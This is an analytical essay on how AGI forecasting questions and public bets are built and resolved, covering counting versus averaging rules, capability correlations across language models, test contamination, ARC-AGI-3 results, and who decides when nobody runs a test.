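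When the required count is low, one easy test can greatly raise the chance of reaching it. Suppose each of the seven events has a 20% chance of happening by the deadline, independently of the others. The chance of at least two is 42%. If one event becomes certain, the opponent needs only one of the other six, and the chance rises to 74%. If all seven were required, the chance would barely change, since six unlikely events would still have to happen.

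When events depend on the same underlying progress, a low required count is less likely to be reached, whereas an all-of rule is more likely to be met. If the seven events either all happen or all fail to happen, each still with a 20% chance, the chance of at least two is only 20%. This dependence helps someone betting that a low count won't be reached.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he said that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. They were right to expect a loss, because both mathematics events had happened by 2025, which settled the 2030 version as well as the 2026 one.

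Counting passes also protected the bet from a test that was nearly impossible to pass honestly. Because MMLU's answer keys contain errors, even a system with perfect knowledge would probably score below 80% in virology and college chemistry. Memorising the keys would not have helped, because the bet excluded results from models that had trained on the test questions. If the bet had required AI to pass every test, Barnett and Besiroglu could have won because of these errors alone.

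Settling the bet by count did not resolve the argument that had prompted it. After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should accept that AGI might be three to seven years away. He refused because his answer depended on the definition of AGI. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

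### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A bet that requires AI to perform most of the tasks on a list is much harder for the optimist to win. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed to a bet that requires AI to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both accept that performing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

Ordinary adults can do the first four tasks, which are to follow a new film and answer questions about its characters and plot, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two more require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four, at the limit of human ability, are writing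 Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. There are no physical tasks, partly because the bettors didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

If AI succeeds, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage would therefore need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be completed, AI would need about an 89% chance on each one, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. However, both men have pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. This makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary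 bet.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought Brundage had accepted terms that were too hard. In *Links For January 2025* (2025), he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but narrowly fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus could then still claim victory. He added that most people would estimate such a discovery to be around the 95th percentile of fast progress.

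The example doesn't quite work, because Marcus needs three failures to win. A system that failed only at the books and the screenplays would still win the bet for Brundage. But Alexander is right about the general difficulty. A system that manages all six of the less demanding tasks still needs two of the last four, so even if it can translate proofs, it must also produce a great book, screenplay or discovery.

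After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on a small amount of further reading. The task has its own strict all-of rule, which requires AI to succeed on all 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. A system that translated each paper correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The judges have the final say and could forgive a single error, but they don't have to.

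#### Who decides, and how the bet stands

A panel of judges, whom both sides must accept, will decide the result. The judges may consult anyone and take months if they need to. A task counts if AI could feasibly do it by the end of 2027 at modest cost, even if no company has tried it because it wouldn't be profitable. This provision is unusual and useful, but it replaces a recorded result with the judges' opinion of what a system could have done.

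Judging these tasks already depends heavily on opinion. The bet's judges can check a legal brief for invented cases, but people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer Prize. A discovery's importance often takes years to become clear, and the judges will have only months. If AI performs seven tasks without dispute, the outcome of the bet may depend on whether three or so judges think a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer.

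The bet remains open in late 2026. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus is one of the bettors, and he made the remark in passing in an article on another subject. His estimate now looks too low. GPT-6 Astra was released shortly afterwards, and its results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games are good evidence on the video game task, though those games are simpler than many commercial ones.

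AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded a separate bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Writing a paper is a different task from translating 20 existing ones, but the concession suggests that the books and screenplays are more likely than the proof task to decide this bet.

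### A score out of 100

Counting passes treats a system that barely misses a pass mark the same as one that can't attempt the test, but adding scores keeps the difference. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides thinking into ten domains, based on a theory of human intelligence, and gives each 10% of the total score. Hendrycks also led the creation of MMLU and APPS, and Marcus is a co-author of the paper.

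| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
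| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

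Each domain has smaller parts with their own weights. In long-term memory retrieval, for example, producing ideas quickly is worth 6% and avoiding invented facts is worth 4%. The test for invented facts includes a question about the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. Both models got four of the six points for producing ideas and none for avoiding invented facts.

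The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade the answers, using the best tests available at the time. This should prevent the problem that arose with MMLU and APPS when developers stopped reporting scores on them. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes name an existing dataset, but they usually treat a good score on it as necessary rather than sufficient. To catch contamination, they recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones.

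Two graders may give the same system different scores, which is a drawback for a forecasting question. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect people to publish their own estimates and judge one another's. A platform that used the score would have to name a grader in advance, or say how the question resolves if one grader gives 89% and another gives 91%.

The question would also have to specify which version of the system counts. Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-4 could not perceive images and give it a zero for visual processing. But OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on exam questions with images in March 2023, so the zero presumably refers to the version first available to the public. For GPT-5, Hendrycks and colleagues used the automatic mode, in which a router chooses between models. A resolver who doubts that this is a single system would need a separate score for one of the models.

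#### What the total leaves out

The total depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If a grader left out vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say other choices could be reasonable. They also leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100% without being able to assemble the model car required by the strong bundle.

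"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges a more serious weakness in its total score. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. The paper therefore recommends publishing the score for every domain as well as the total. It also compares the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which fits an all-of rule better than a sum. If only the weakest domain counted, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

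The definition ultimately requires full marks in every domain, because only a total score of 100% counts as AGI. Lower scores measure progress. A question writer would probably set the bar below 100%, since one disputed mark could otherwise prevent the question from resolving, but strong domains could then compensate for missing ones.

Progress in the total can be misleading too. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out about two and a half years earlier. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But none of that gain came from long-term memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked. GPT-5 was also at or near full marks in three of the domains that had improved, so those could add almost nothing more.

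### The three rules on one set of results

A hypothetical bundle has five tests, each scored out of 100 with a pass mark of 80. A system scores 84 in conversation, 96 in an academic exam, 92 in programming, 88 in learning a new game and 30 in remembering the previous week's work. The table shows the outcome of applying three rules to these scores and to some variations.

| Results | All five tests | Any four tests | Average of at least 80 |
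|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Not met | Met | Not met (78) |
| Memory improves to 80 | Met | Met | Met (88) |
| A harder exam, on which the system scores 60 | Not met | Not met | Not met (70.8) |
| Nobody runs the game test | Not met | Not met | Depends on how the rule treats a missing score |

#### A missing ability

The system fails the all-of rule because of its poor memory. Under the four-of-five rule, the memory score makes no difference, even if it were zero. The average is two points too low, but perfect scores in the exam and in programming would raise it to 80.4 with no improvement in memory. Whether a system should be able to pass despite poor memory depends on the question. For a question about AI that can take over an office job, a system that forgets last week's work should probably not qualify.

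#### An unexpectedly easy test

Suppose the question writer meant the exam to be hard, and the system would have scored 60 on a suitable one. Under the four-of-five rule, the easy exam gives the system its fourth pass, so it succeeds when it would otherwise have failed. The easy exam also adds 7.2 points to the average, but that isn't enough to change the result here. It has no effect under the all-of rule, because the system still fails the memory test. The same thing happened on a larger scale with MATH, an easy test among seven that gave Barnett's opponents one of the two passes they needed.

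#### A test that nobody runs

Without the game score, the system has three known passes, one too few for the four-of-five rule. If nobody had run the memory test instead, the system would still have met the rule, because it passed the other four tests. So the rule allows one gap, whether from a missing ability, a faulty test or a test that nobody runs, but not two.

An average needs a rule for missing scores. If the missing game test counts as zero, the system averages 60.4. If the resolver ignores that test and averages the other four, the system gets 75.5. The resolver can also work out that the system would need at least 98 on the game test to average 80, and might reasonably decide that the test isn't worth running.

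### Looser rules for the Metaculus questions

Requiring any three of four tests instead of all four could raise the probability a great deal or hardly at all. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of being passed, the chance of passing all four is 41%, while the chance of passing at least three is 82%. If the tests are always passed together, both chances are 80%. In the model with a fast and a slow future, the change raises the chance from 50% to 77%. A large gap between forecasts on two such questions would therefore suggest that people expect one test to be passed later than the rest.

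Under a three-of-four rule, a system could meet the weak question's criteria without passing a Turing test with well-informed judges. A single system such as GPT-6 Astra could qualify on Winograd schemas, the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*, although someone would still have to run the first two tests and check whether the game result met the question's conditions. However, the question would no longer require its broadest test, which is also the only one that lets a judge look for the system's weaknesses.

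The same rule would let the strong question resolve without a robot, but failing the model car task would use up the one permitted miss. The system would then have to pass MMLU, so the faulty virology answer key would still need correcting even under the looser rule.

A writer could also combine a total with a minimum, as the strong bundle already does within MMLU. In the invented results, requiring an average of 80 and no score below 50 would still exclude the forgetful system. If its memory score rose to 50, its average would be 82 and it would qualify, even though its memory would still be weaker than its exam performance. The minimum brings back one problem of the all-of rule, because a single test that nobody runs can keep the question open.

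## Whether passing every test would show general intelligence

The headlines of the two Metaculus questions are about general AI, but the criteria of each cover only four tests. To get from the tests to general intelligence, a reader has to accept four premises:

- The tests are diverse, so no single narrow skill is enough to pass them.
- One system passes them all.
- Nobody built that system for those tests.
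- Whatever passes such a varied set without special preparation can do much else.

In one forum exchange, a user defended the questions by arguing that a system able to meet four such different indicators would have to be general enough for many other tasks. The unified-system clause requires a single system to meet all four, but whether that system could also do many other tasks is an empirical question about AI systems.

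### Do abilities go together in AI?

People with strong verbal skills tend to have better memory and spatial skills too. Scores on two ability tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many test scores. In people, the largest dimension accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores. Psychologists call this dimension general intelligence, and it is why they can learn something about a person's other abilities from a short set of tests.

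In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied the method to 591 language models. Their 12 tests included WinoGrande and several groups of MMLU subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and one dimension accounted for 66% of the variance.

Other researchers found a similar pattern in different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten popular benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 varied tasks from a public leaderboard, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used major models from six companies. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer benchmarks, including some in which models operate a computer.

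| Source | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| People, for comparison | – | – | 40–50% |

The structure isn't always this simple. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier analysis of 29 models, reports a mean correlation of 0.56 and three dimensions that roughly correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

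Abilities seem to correlate at least as strongly across language models as across people. This supports the premise that a system which passes four tests can do other things as well. But the correlation only reflects how models rank against one another, so it doesn't show that they match people at those other things. If models rank in the same order at mathematics and at mazes, the two rankings correlate perfectly, even if a child could beat every model at mazes.

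These studies also provide little evidence about half the tests in each bundle, because Turing tests, Atari games and robot assembly differ from most benchmarks in the data. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, which is one reason they avoided calling their dimension "artificial general intelligence".

### More correlation means less diversity

If abilities are strongly correlated, a system that passes the bundle is more likely to have other abilities too. But the tests are then also less diverse than they look, so passing four of them adds less evidence beyond passing one.

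Suppose a single dimension accounts for 66% of the variance in every test, as in Ilić and Gignac's data, and the rest is specific to each test. Models' scores on one test then account for 44% of the variance in another, and their totals over four tests account for 58% of the variance in a fifth. If the dimension accounted for only 45%, as in people, the figures would be 20% and 34%. Adding tests improves the prediction in both cases, but even four tests leave a large part of the variance in a fifth unexplained.

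By this standard, the two written tests in the weak bundle were a good choice. In Ilić and Gignac's data, WinoGrande correlated at about 0.9 with tests of world knowledge but at only 0.47 with one set of elementary mathematics questions. Krakauer compared 28 pairs of benchmarks, and the weakest correlation, 0.42, was between WinoGrande and the MATH data set.

The written tests in the strong bundle may also be fairly distinct. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Few models had scores on both, so this is only weak evidence.

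### Why scores rise together

Progress over time partly explains the correlations. A 2025 model beats a 2022 model at almost everything, so a sample spanning several years will show strong correlations even if abilities vary independently among models of the same age. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the largest dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%, still well above the human figure.

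The share of variance in scores that one dimension explains may be falling among newer models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among just four models released from September 2024 onwards. If the trend is real, passing one kind of test is becoming less predictive of passing another.

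Model size could also explain the dominant dimension. Kearns argues that this dimension is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. When Kearns added size to the analysis and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the single dimension split into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But the S-shaped curve alone produced almost the same split, so the split doesn't seem to be due to controlling for size. Size and generality are also compatible explanations, because if larger models are better at nearly everything, they are more general.

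Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on public leaderboards are near-copies, made by lightly retraining, merging or compressing a small number of base models. Thousands of entries therefore carry much less information than thousands of independent models would. Ilić and Gignac had cut an initial 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, and got very similar results from two larger samples, so near-copies probably don't explain the pattern. Hardy and colleagues also find that a general dimension plus a separate one for each benchmark fits the data best, so each test measures something of its own.

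Epoch AI raises the most important question for a bundle, which is what causes the general dimension. It describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

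In the deep world, a system that passes the weak bundle can probably do many things that nobody tested. In the contingent world, it can do the things its developer paid for, but it may lack abilities that nobody wants to buy.

Epoch AI finds modest evidence for the contingent view. The second-largest dimension in its data, which is only borderline significant, separates Anthropic's Claude models from other models. Relative to their overall level, the Claude models are good at multi-step computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on programming. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent view.

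If the contingent view is right, the odd tests are the most valuable. Companies have commercial reasons to improve a model's mathematics and programming, but almost none to teach it to play a 1980s Atari game or assemble a toy Ferrari. Passing those tests is better evidence of abilities that nobody set out to build, unless the forecasting question becomes famous enough for developers to train for it.

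### Do the tests measure what they name?

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, states that a model that does well on a valid benchmark of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but that a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or misleading.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less. But among tests of ability, benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as closely as benchmarks with the same label. One test of social bias ranked the models more as the reasoning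 tests did than as other bias tests did.

Epoch AI found that, as expected, test scores correlated slightly more within a category (median 0.79) than between categories (median 0.68). Calling one component "common sense" and another "mathematics" is still poor evidence that they test separate abilities.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, could agree more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. This is less of a problem for the strong bundle because its four components use four kinds of marking: a judge's verdict, inspection of a finished car, multiple-choice answers, and programs that a grader runs. In the weak bundle, Winograd schemas and most SAT questions are both multiple choice.

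A more basic objection is that no data set can measure general ability, because even a large one contains only the particular tasks its makers chose. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors made this argument in 2021 about popular benchmarks that researchers treated as milestones towards general AI. This is a good reason not to say that a bundle measures generality directly. But every exam samples from a larger subject, and people still learn something from the results. A bundle's value as evidence depends on how well its results predict performance on other tasks, and AI differs from people in ways that can mislead a judge about this.

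Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests that most people find manageable and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. On an easy version with images, 11 people averaged 0.96 out of 1 from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical attempts, even with a complete record of its earlier moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version when the researchers added a text description to the images.

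Overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so general capability still mattered a lot. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, were almost unrelated to that average (0.09). A person who could answer university-level questions in dozens of subjects would have no trouble with these puzzles, but some of the models that could answer such questions struggled with them. The sample was small, though, and stronger models have since appeared.

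### Systems built for the tests

A model fine-tuned on all four tests might satisfy the unified-system clause, but its passing would be much weaker evidence of general intelligence than a pass by a model without such training, because training for the tests can produce the four skills without producing others.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, in the sense that it could learn most office jobs. Suppose also that a general system would pass the bundle 60% of the time and any other system 5% of the time. If the system passes, the reader should raise the 10% to 57%. But if training for the tests lets systems that aren't general pass 20% of the time, the reader should raise it to only 25%. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence of generality if nobody built the system for the tests, but the criteria don't include that condition.

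In Krakauer's summary, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that masters a game in an afternoon has learned more efficiently than one that needs 47 years of play, even if both get the same final score.

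The weak bundle partly addresses Chollet's objection. It limits practice at *Montezuma's Revenge* to 100 hours, and in some versions it also limits the SAT exams in the training data. The strong bundle is harder but has no such limits, so a developer could use any amount of training data for any component. Only the model car task might test fast learning, and only if the resolver chose a kit that the robot had never seen.

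#### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of preparing for a test. His machine stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in a conversation of a fixed length, and it does nothing but look up those replies. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them.

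Nobody could build Block's machine for a two-hour test. If the judge types 2,000 words and has two sensible choices for each, the machine needs replies to about 10⁶⁰² different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that passes has to work out its replies more efficiently, which is much closer to what people mean by intelligence. Block's argument therefore shows that passing a conversation test isn't the same as being intelligent, but it does little to weaken a pass as evidence of intelligence.

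The same objection applies in practice to the fixed tests, because someone could actually build Block's machine for them. A lookup table for MMLU needs only 14,042 letters. A table for APPS needs 3,000 stored programs, and one for *Montezuma's Revenge* needs a single list of button presses if the game has no added randomness. Contamination can produce a partial version of such a table by accident.

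### What a conversation can contain

The best reply to these objections is that an adversarial conversation has no fixed content. A judge can paste in a Winograd schema, an SAT problem or a question from MMLU, ask for a short program, or invent a card game and play it. The strong bundle also allows images and audio. Since the judge can make up tasks on the day, a developer can't train on the questions, and a system with only four narrow skills would soon be given a task that needs a different one.

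This reply answers the objection about fine-tuning, and much of the objection that a finite test can't measure general ability. The other written tests then serve as a safeguard against inattentive judges, since a system that fooled the panel would still have to answer 14,042 questions. With ideal judges they would be unnecessary, because the conversation could include them.

However, even a test that allows any question has time for only a few. Suppose a judge sets 40 short tasks in two hours, chosen at random from those a person could do. If the system fails at one task in 20, the judge has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails at one in 100, the chance is 33%. Good judges find failures more often than random selection would because they know where AI tends to fail. Untrained judges may do much worse, and in Jones and Bergen's experiments they mostly made small talk.

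Even a good conversation can't test some abilities. A judge can't find out in two hours whether a system will remember the exchange next week, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The judge also can't assign a month-long project or watch the system handle physical objects.

### What both bundles leave out

Critics on forums often object that the tests are short, so a system might pass all of them and still be unable to replace most office workers because it loses track of work that takes days. The objection applies to the written tests, which take hours at most, but less to assembling the model car. That could take a hobbyist 17 hours or more, and early mistakes can cause problems later.

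So far, events have not followed the order these critics feared. Claude Opus 4.7 has rewritten a piece of software, a job that would probably take a person weeks, but nobody has shown that it passes every test in either bundle. The lack of long tasks in both bundles is still a serious omission, because a question about AGI should depend on the ability to do them.

Neither bundle tests original research. One forum user, who worried about AI that improves itself, thought the tests covered this because they indicated human-level ability at nearly every kind of work, including AI research. Another replied that none of the indicators had anything to do with self-improvement. The first user assumed that an AI that passes the tests can do much else. That assumption has the least support for research, which is about as far from the tests as intellectual work gets. Someone who cares about automated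 research would do better to forecast it directly.

A third gap is that the tests require little independent action. Of the eight components, only the game and the model car require a system to pursue a goal through many steps by itself. Aguirre now describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says that the correlations between human abilities are imperfect and may be quite different in AI.

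Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small play-money market on whether these gaps will matter. It resolves "yes" if the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that settles the strong question AGI. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing new medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or whether it only lacks scale and resources. Traders put the chance of "yes" at 76%. The figure is weak evidence because so little money is at stake, but it is a direct forecast of whether the inference from passing the tests to general intelligence will fail.

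### ARC-AGI-3, a test built to resist preparation

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, follows Chollet in defining AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan. People can solve all of the games, some of which ARC Prize keeps private.

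ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Before launch, its researchers expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person would.

GPT-6 Astra overturned that expectation in 2026. In its best set-up, it used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human median. This is the strongest evidence yet against the claim that language models have only the skills their developers trained into them. Astra has also played *Montezuma's Revenge* through level 3 and would very probably pass the Winograd component, so it looks like a system that does well on parts of a bundle and can also learn things outside it.

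Learning an unfamiliar puzzle game is similar to learning an Atari game, so Astra's results are better evidence that it could learn an Atari game than that it could run a company. The count of actions also leaves out what Astra learned in training, although the human players had years of experience with games too.

The headline score depends on the harness. Astra's best result was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. Depending on the amount of reasoning, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard harness but hardly varied under the other. Astra's main difficulty was therefore probably keeping track of what it had already worked out, rather than understanding the games.

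Either figure can be defended. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with them. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which are the same for every company's model. If a forecasting question had set a pass mark of 90% without mentioning the harness, the resolver would have had to choose between these views, and that choice would have decided the outcome.

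Although ARC Prize designed its test around the quality that Chollet found missing from benchmarks, it announced in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this after Astra's result. Its reason was that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Definition, evidence or marker

How much these objections matter depends on the role that a bundle plays. It could be a definition, sufficient evidence or a correlated marker.

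If a bundle is a definition, AGI means whatever passes the tests. Early wordings of the weak question defined "an artificial general intelligence" this way, by the four tests. Hendrycks and colleagues' score is also a definition, though a much broader one. No counterexample can refute a definition, so a fine-tuned model or even Block's machine would count as AGI if it passed. But calling a system AGI would then add no information beyond its test results.

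If a bundle is sufficient evidence of general intelligence, any system that passes it is almost certainly general, though a general system might still fail, for instance because it has no robot hands. Defenders of the questions usually have this claim in mind, and a single narrow system that passed every test would disprove it. The strong bundle comes close to being sufficient if expert judges run the conversation and the kit is new to the robot. The weak bundle does not, because two of its four components are fixed written tests and a third is a famous game.

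Calling a bundle a correlated marker is a more modest claim. It means that systems tend to start passing the tests around the time AI becomes general in some broader sense. A marker can be early or late and still be useful, as long as the gap is fairly stable. The weak bundle fits this role best. Aguirre's wording suggests a similar view. In a 2025 table, he gives "weak" AGI as another name for general-purpose AI at about the average human level, and lists OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples, though neither had met the weak bundle. He also describes the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions as being about AGI "by some definition".

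If a company trained a model on the four tests so that it could announce it had built AGI, passing them would no longer indicate anything about the model's other abilities. A question writer who wants a pass to count as evidence should therefore write criteria that guard against such training. The simplest way is to add a component whose tasks only a small committee sees before the day of the test.

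## Resolving the question when nobody runs the test

Current AI systems could probably pass most of the tests in the two bundles, but several of the tests have no published result that meets their conditions. A resolver can wait for a published result, accept someone's claim that a system can pass, or arrange the test. This choice can move the resolution date by years. It also affects how much weight to give the fact that two of the industry's best-known executives spoke of the arrival of AGI in autumn 2026.

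### Why the tests go unrun

The Loebner Prize ended in 2019, so nobody awards the silver medal that the weak question mentions. Developers stopped reporting APPS and WinoGrande as newer benchmarks replaced them. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* leads with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a test of advanced mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Neither bundle includes any of these tests.

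Cost only partly explains why nobody runs these tests. The interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would take 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the human participants'. At $150 an hour, that comes to $6,300. ARC Prize puts the cost of its two main runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000 and $19,000. Recruitment and supervision would add to the cost of a Turing test, but an organisation that can afford the ARC-AGI-3 runs could probably afford a Turing test too. Only the model car test is very expensive, because it requires robot arms, spare kits and a team of engineers.

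A bigger problem is that nobody who could run the tests has much to gain from doing so. A developer whose model passed would settle a forecasting question few customers care about, and would have to show that its model can deceive people. Forecasting platforms publish questions but don't usually run experiments. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about an adversarial Turing test, one trader asked when the tests would take place and whether a committee held them every year. Another replied that probably none were planned.

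### "Has passed" and "would pass if tried"

*AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" the test. Read literally, this doesn't require anyone to run the test. Without a result that other people can check, someone has to infer from other evidence whether a system would pass.

Whether an untested system would have passed also depends on how much work people are assumed to put into adapting it. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* sets an unusually clear limit. If nobody reports a success, and no failure is reported in the last quarter of 2025, the market resolves to the creator's probability that an existing AI could have beaten the community with four months of one engineer's time, including fine-tuning the model and building software around it. Without such a limit, almost any system "would pass" after enough work,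 because that work could amount to building a new system.

The table gives the possible resolution dates in an invented case. A model released in October 2026 could pass every component, but nobody knows this yet. Its developer says so in March 2027, and a committee agrees in September 2027. A university runs the last missing test in June 2029 and publishes the result in November.

| Rule | Resolution date |
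|---|---|
| First date on which a capable system exists | October 2026 |
| Developer's statement | March 2027 |
| Committee's vote | September 2027 |
| Successful test | June 2029 |
| Publication of the result | November 2029 |
| Annul if nobody has run the test by the end of 2028 | None |

The dates span more than three years, even though the system is the same in every row. Barnett's later question about a single Turing test uses the publication rule and resolves on the date of a credible document reporting a pass, so a slow journal alone could delay resolution.

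The choice can change how the question resolves as well as when. Most experts would say that a system with perfect knowledge could pass MMLU, but errors in the virology answer key would almost certainly make it fail. A judgement about what a system could do tends to ignore faults in the test, which is sometimes an advantage but departs from the criteria as written.

### Six ways to settle the question

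#### Wait for a demonstration

Under the strictest rule, the question stays open until someone publicly shows a system meeting every component. A trader on another Manifold market, about the year AGI arrives, asked what would happen if AI could in principle count as AGI but nobody had packaged it to meet the criteria. The market's creator was inclined to say that it wouldn't count yet.

If a question resolves only once every test has been run, nobody has to trust an expert or a company, but the date depends partly on when someone decides to run the tests. Suppose a system that could pass every test exists from the start of 2027, and each year there is a 30% chance that someone stages the one missing test. The chance that the question resolves by the end of 2029 is then 66%. If two tests are missing and different groups decide independently whether to stage them, the chance falls to 43%.

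#### Accept the developer's statement

The strong question can resolve if developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria. The weak question probably allows this too, since the two share much of their wording. Some facts are available only from the developer, such as how many SAT exams a model trained on or how many hours it practised an Atari game. A statement can also make private test results public.

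However, developers have an interest in the answer. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* compared relying on industry experts to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition of AGI is less suitable as a public standard when its author benefits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition false. The paper proposes asking who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, who checks it from outside and who may revise it.

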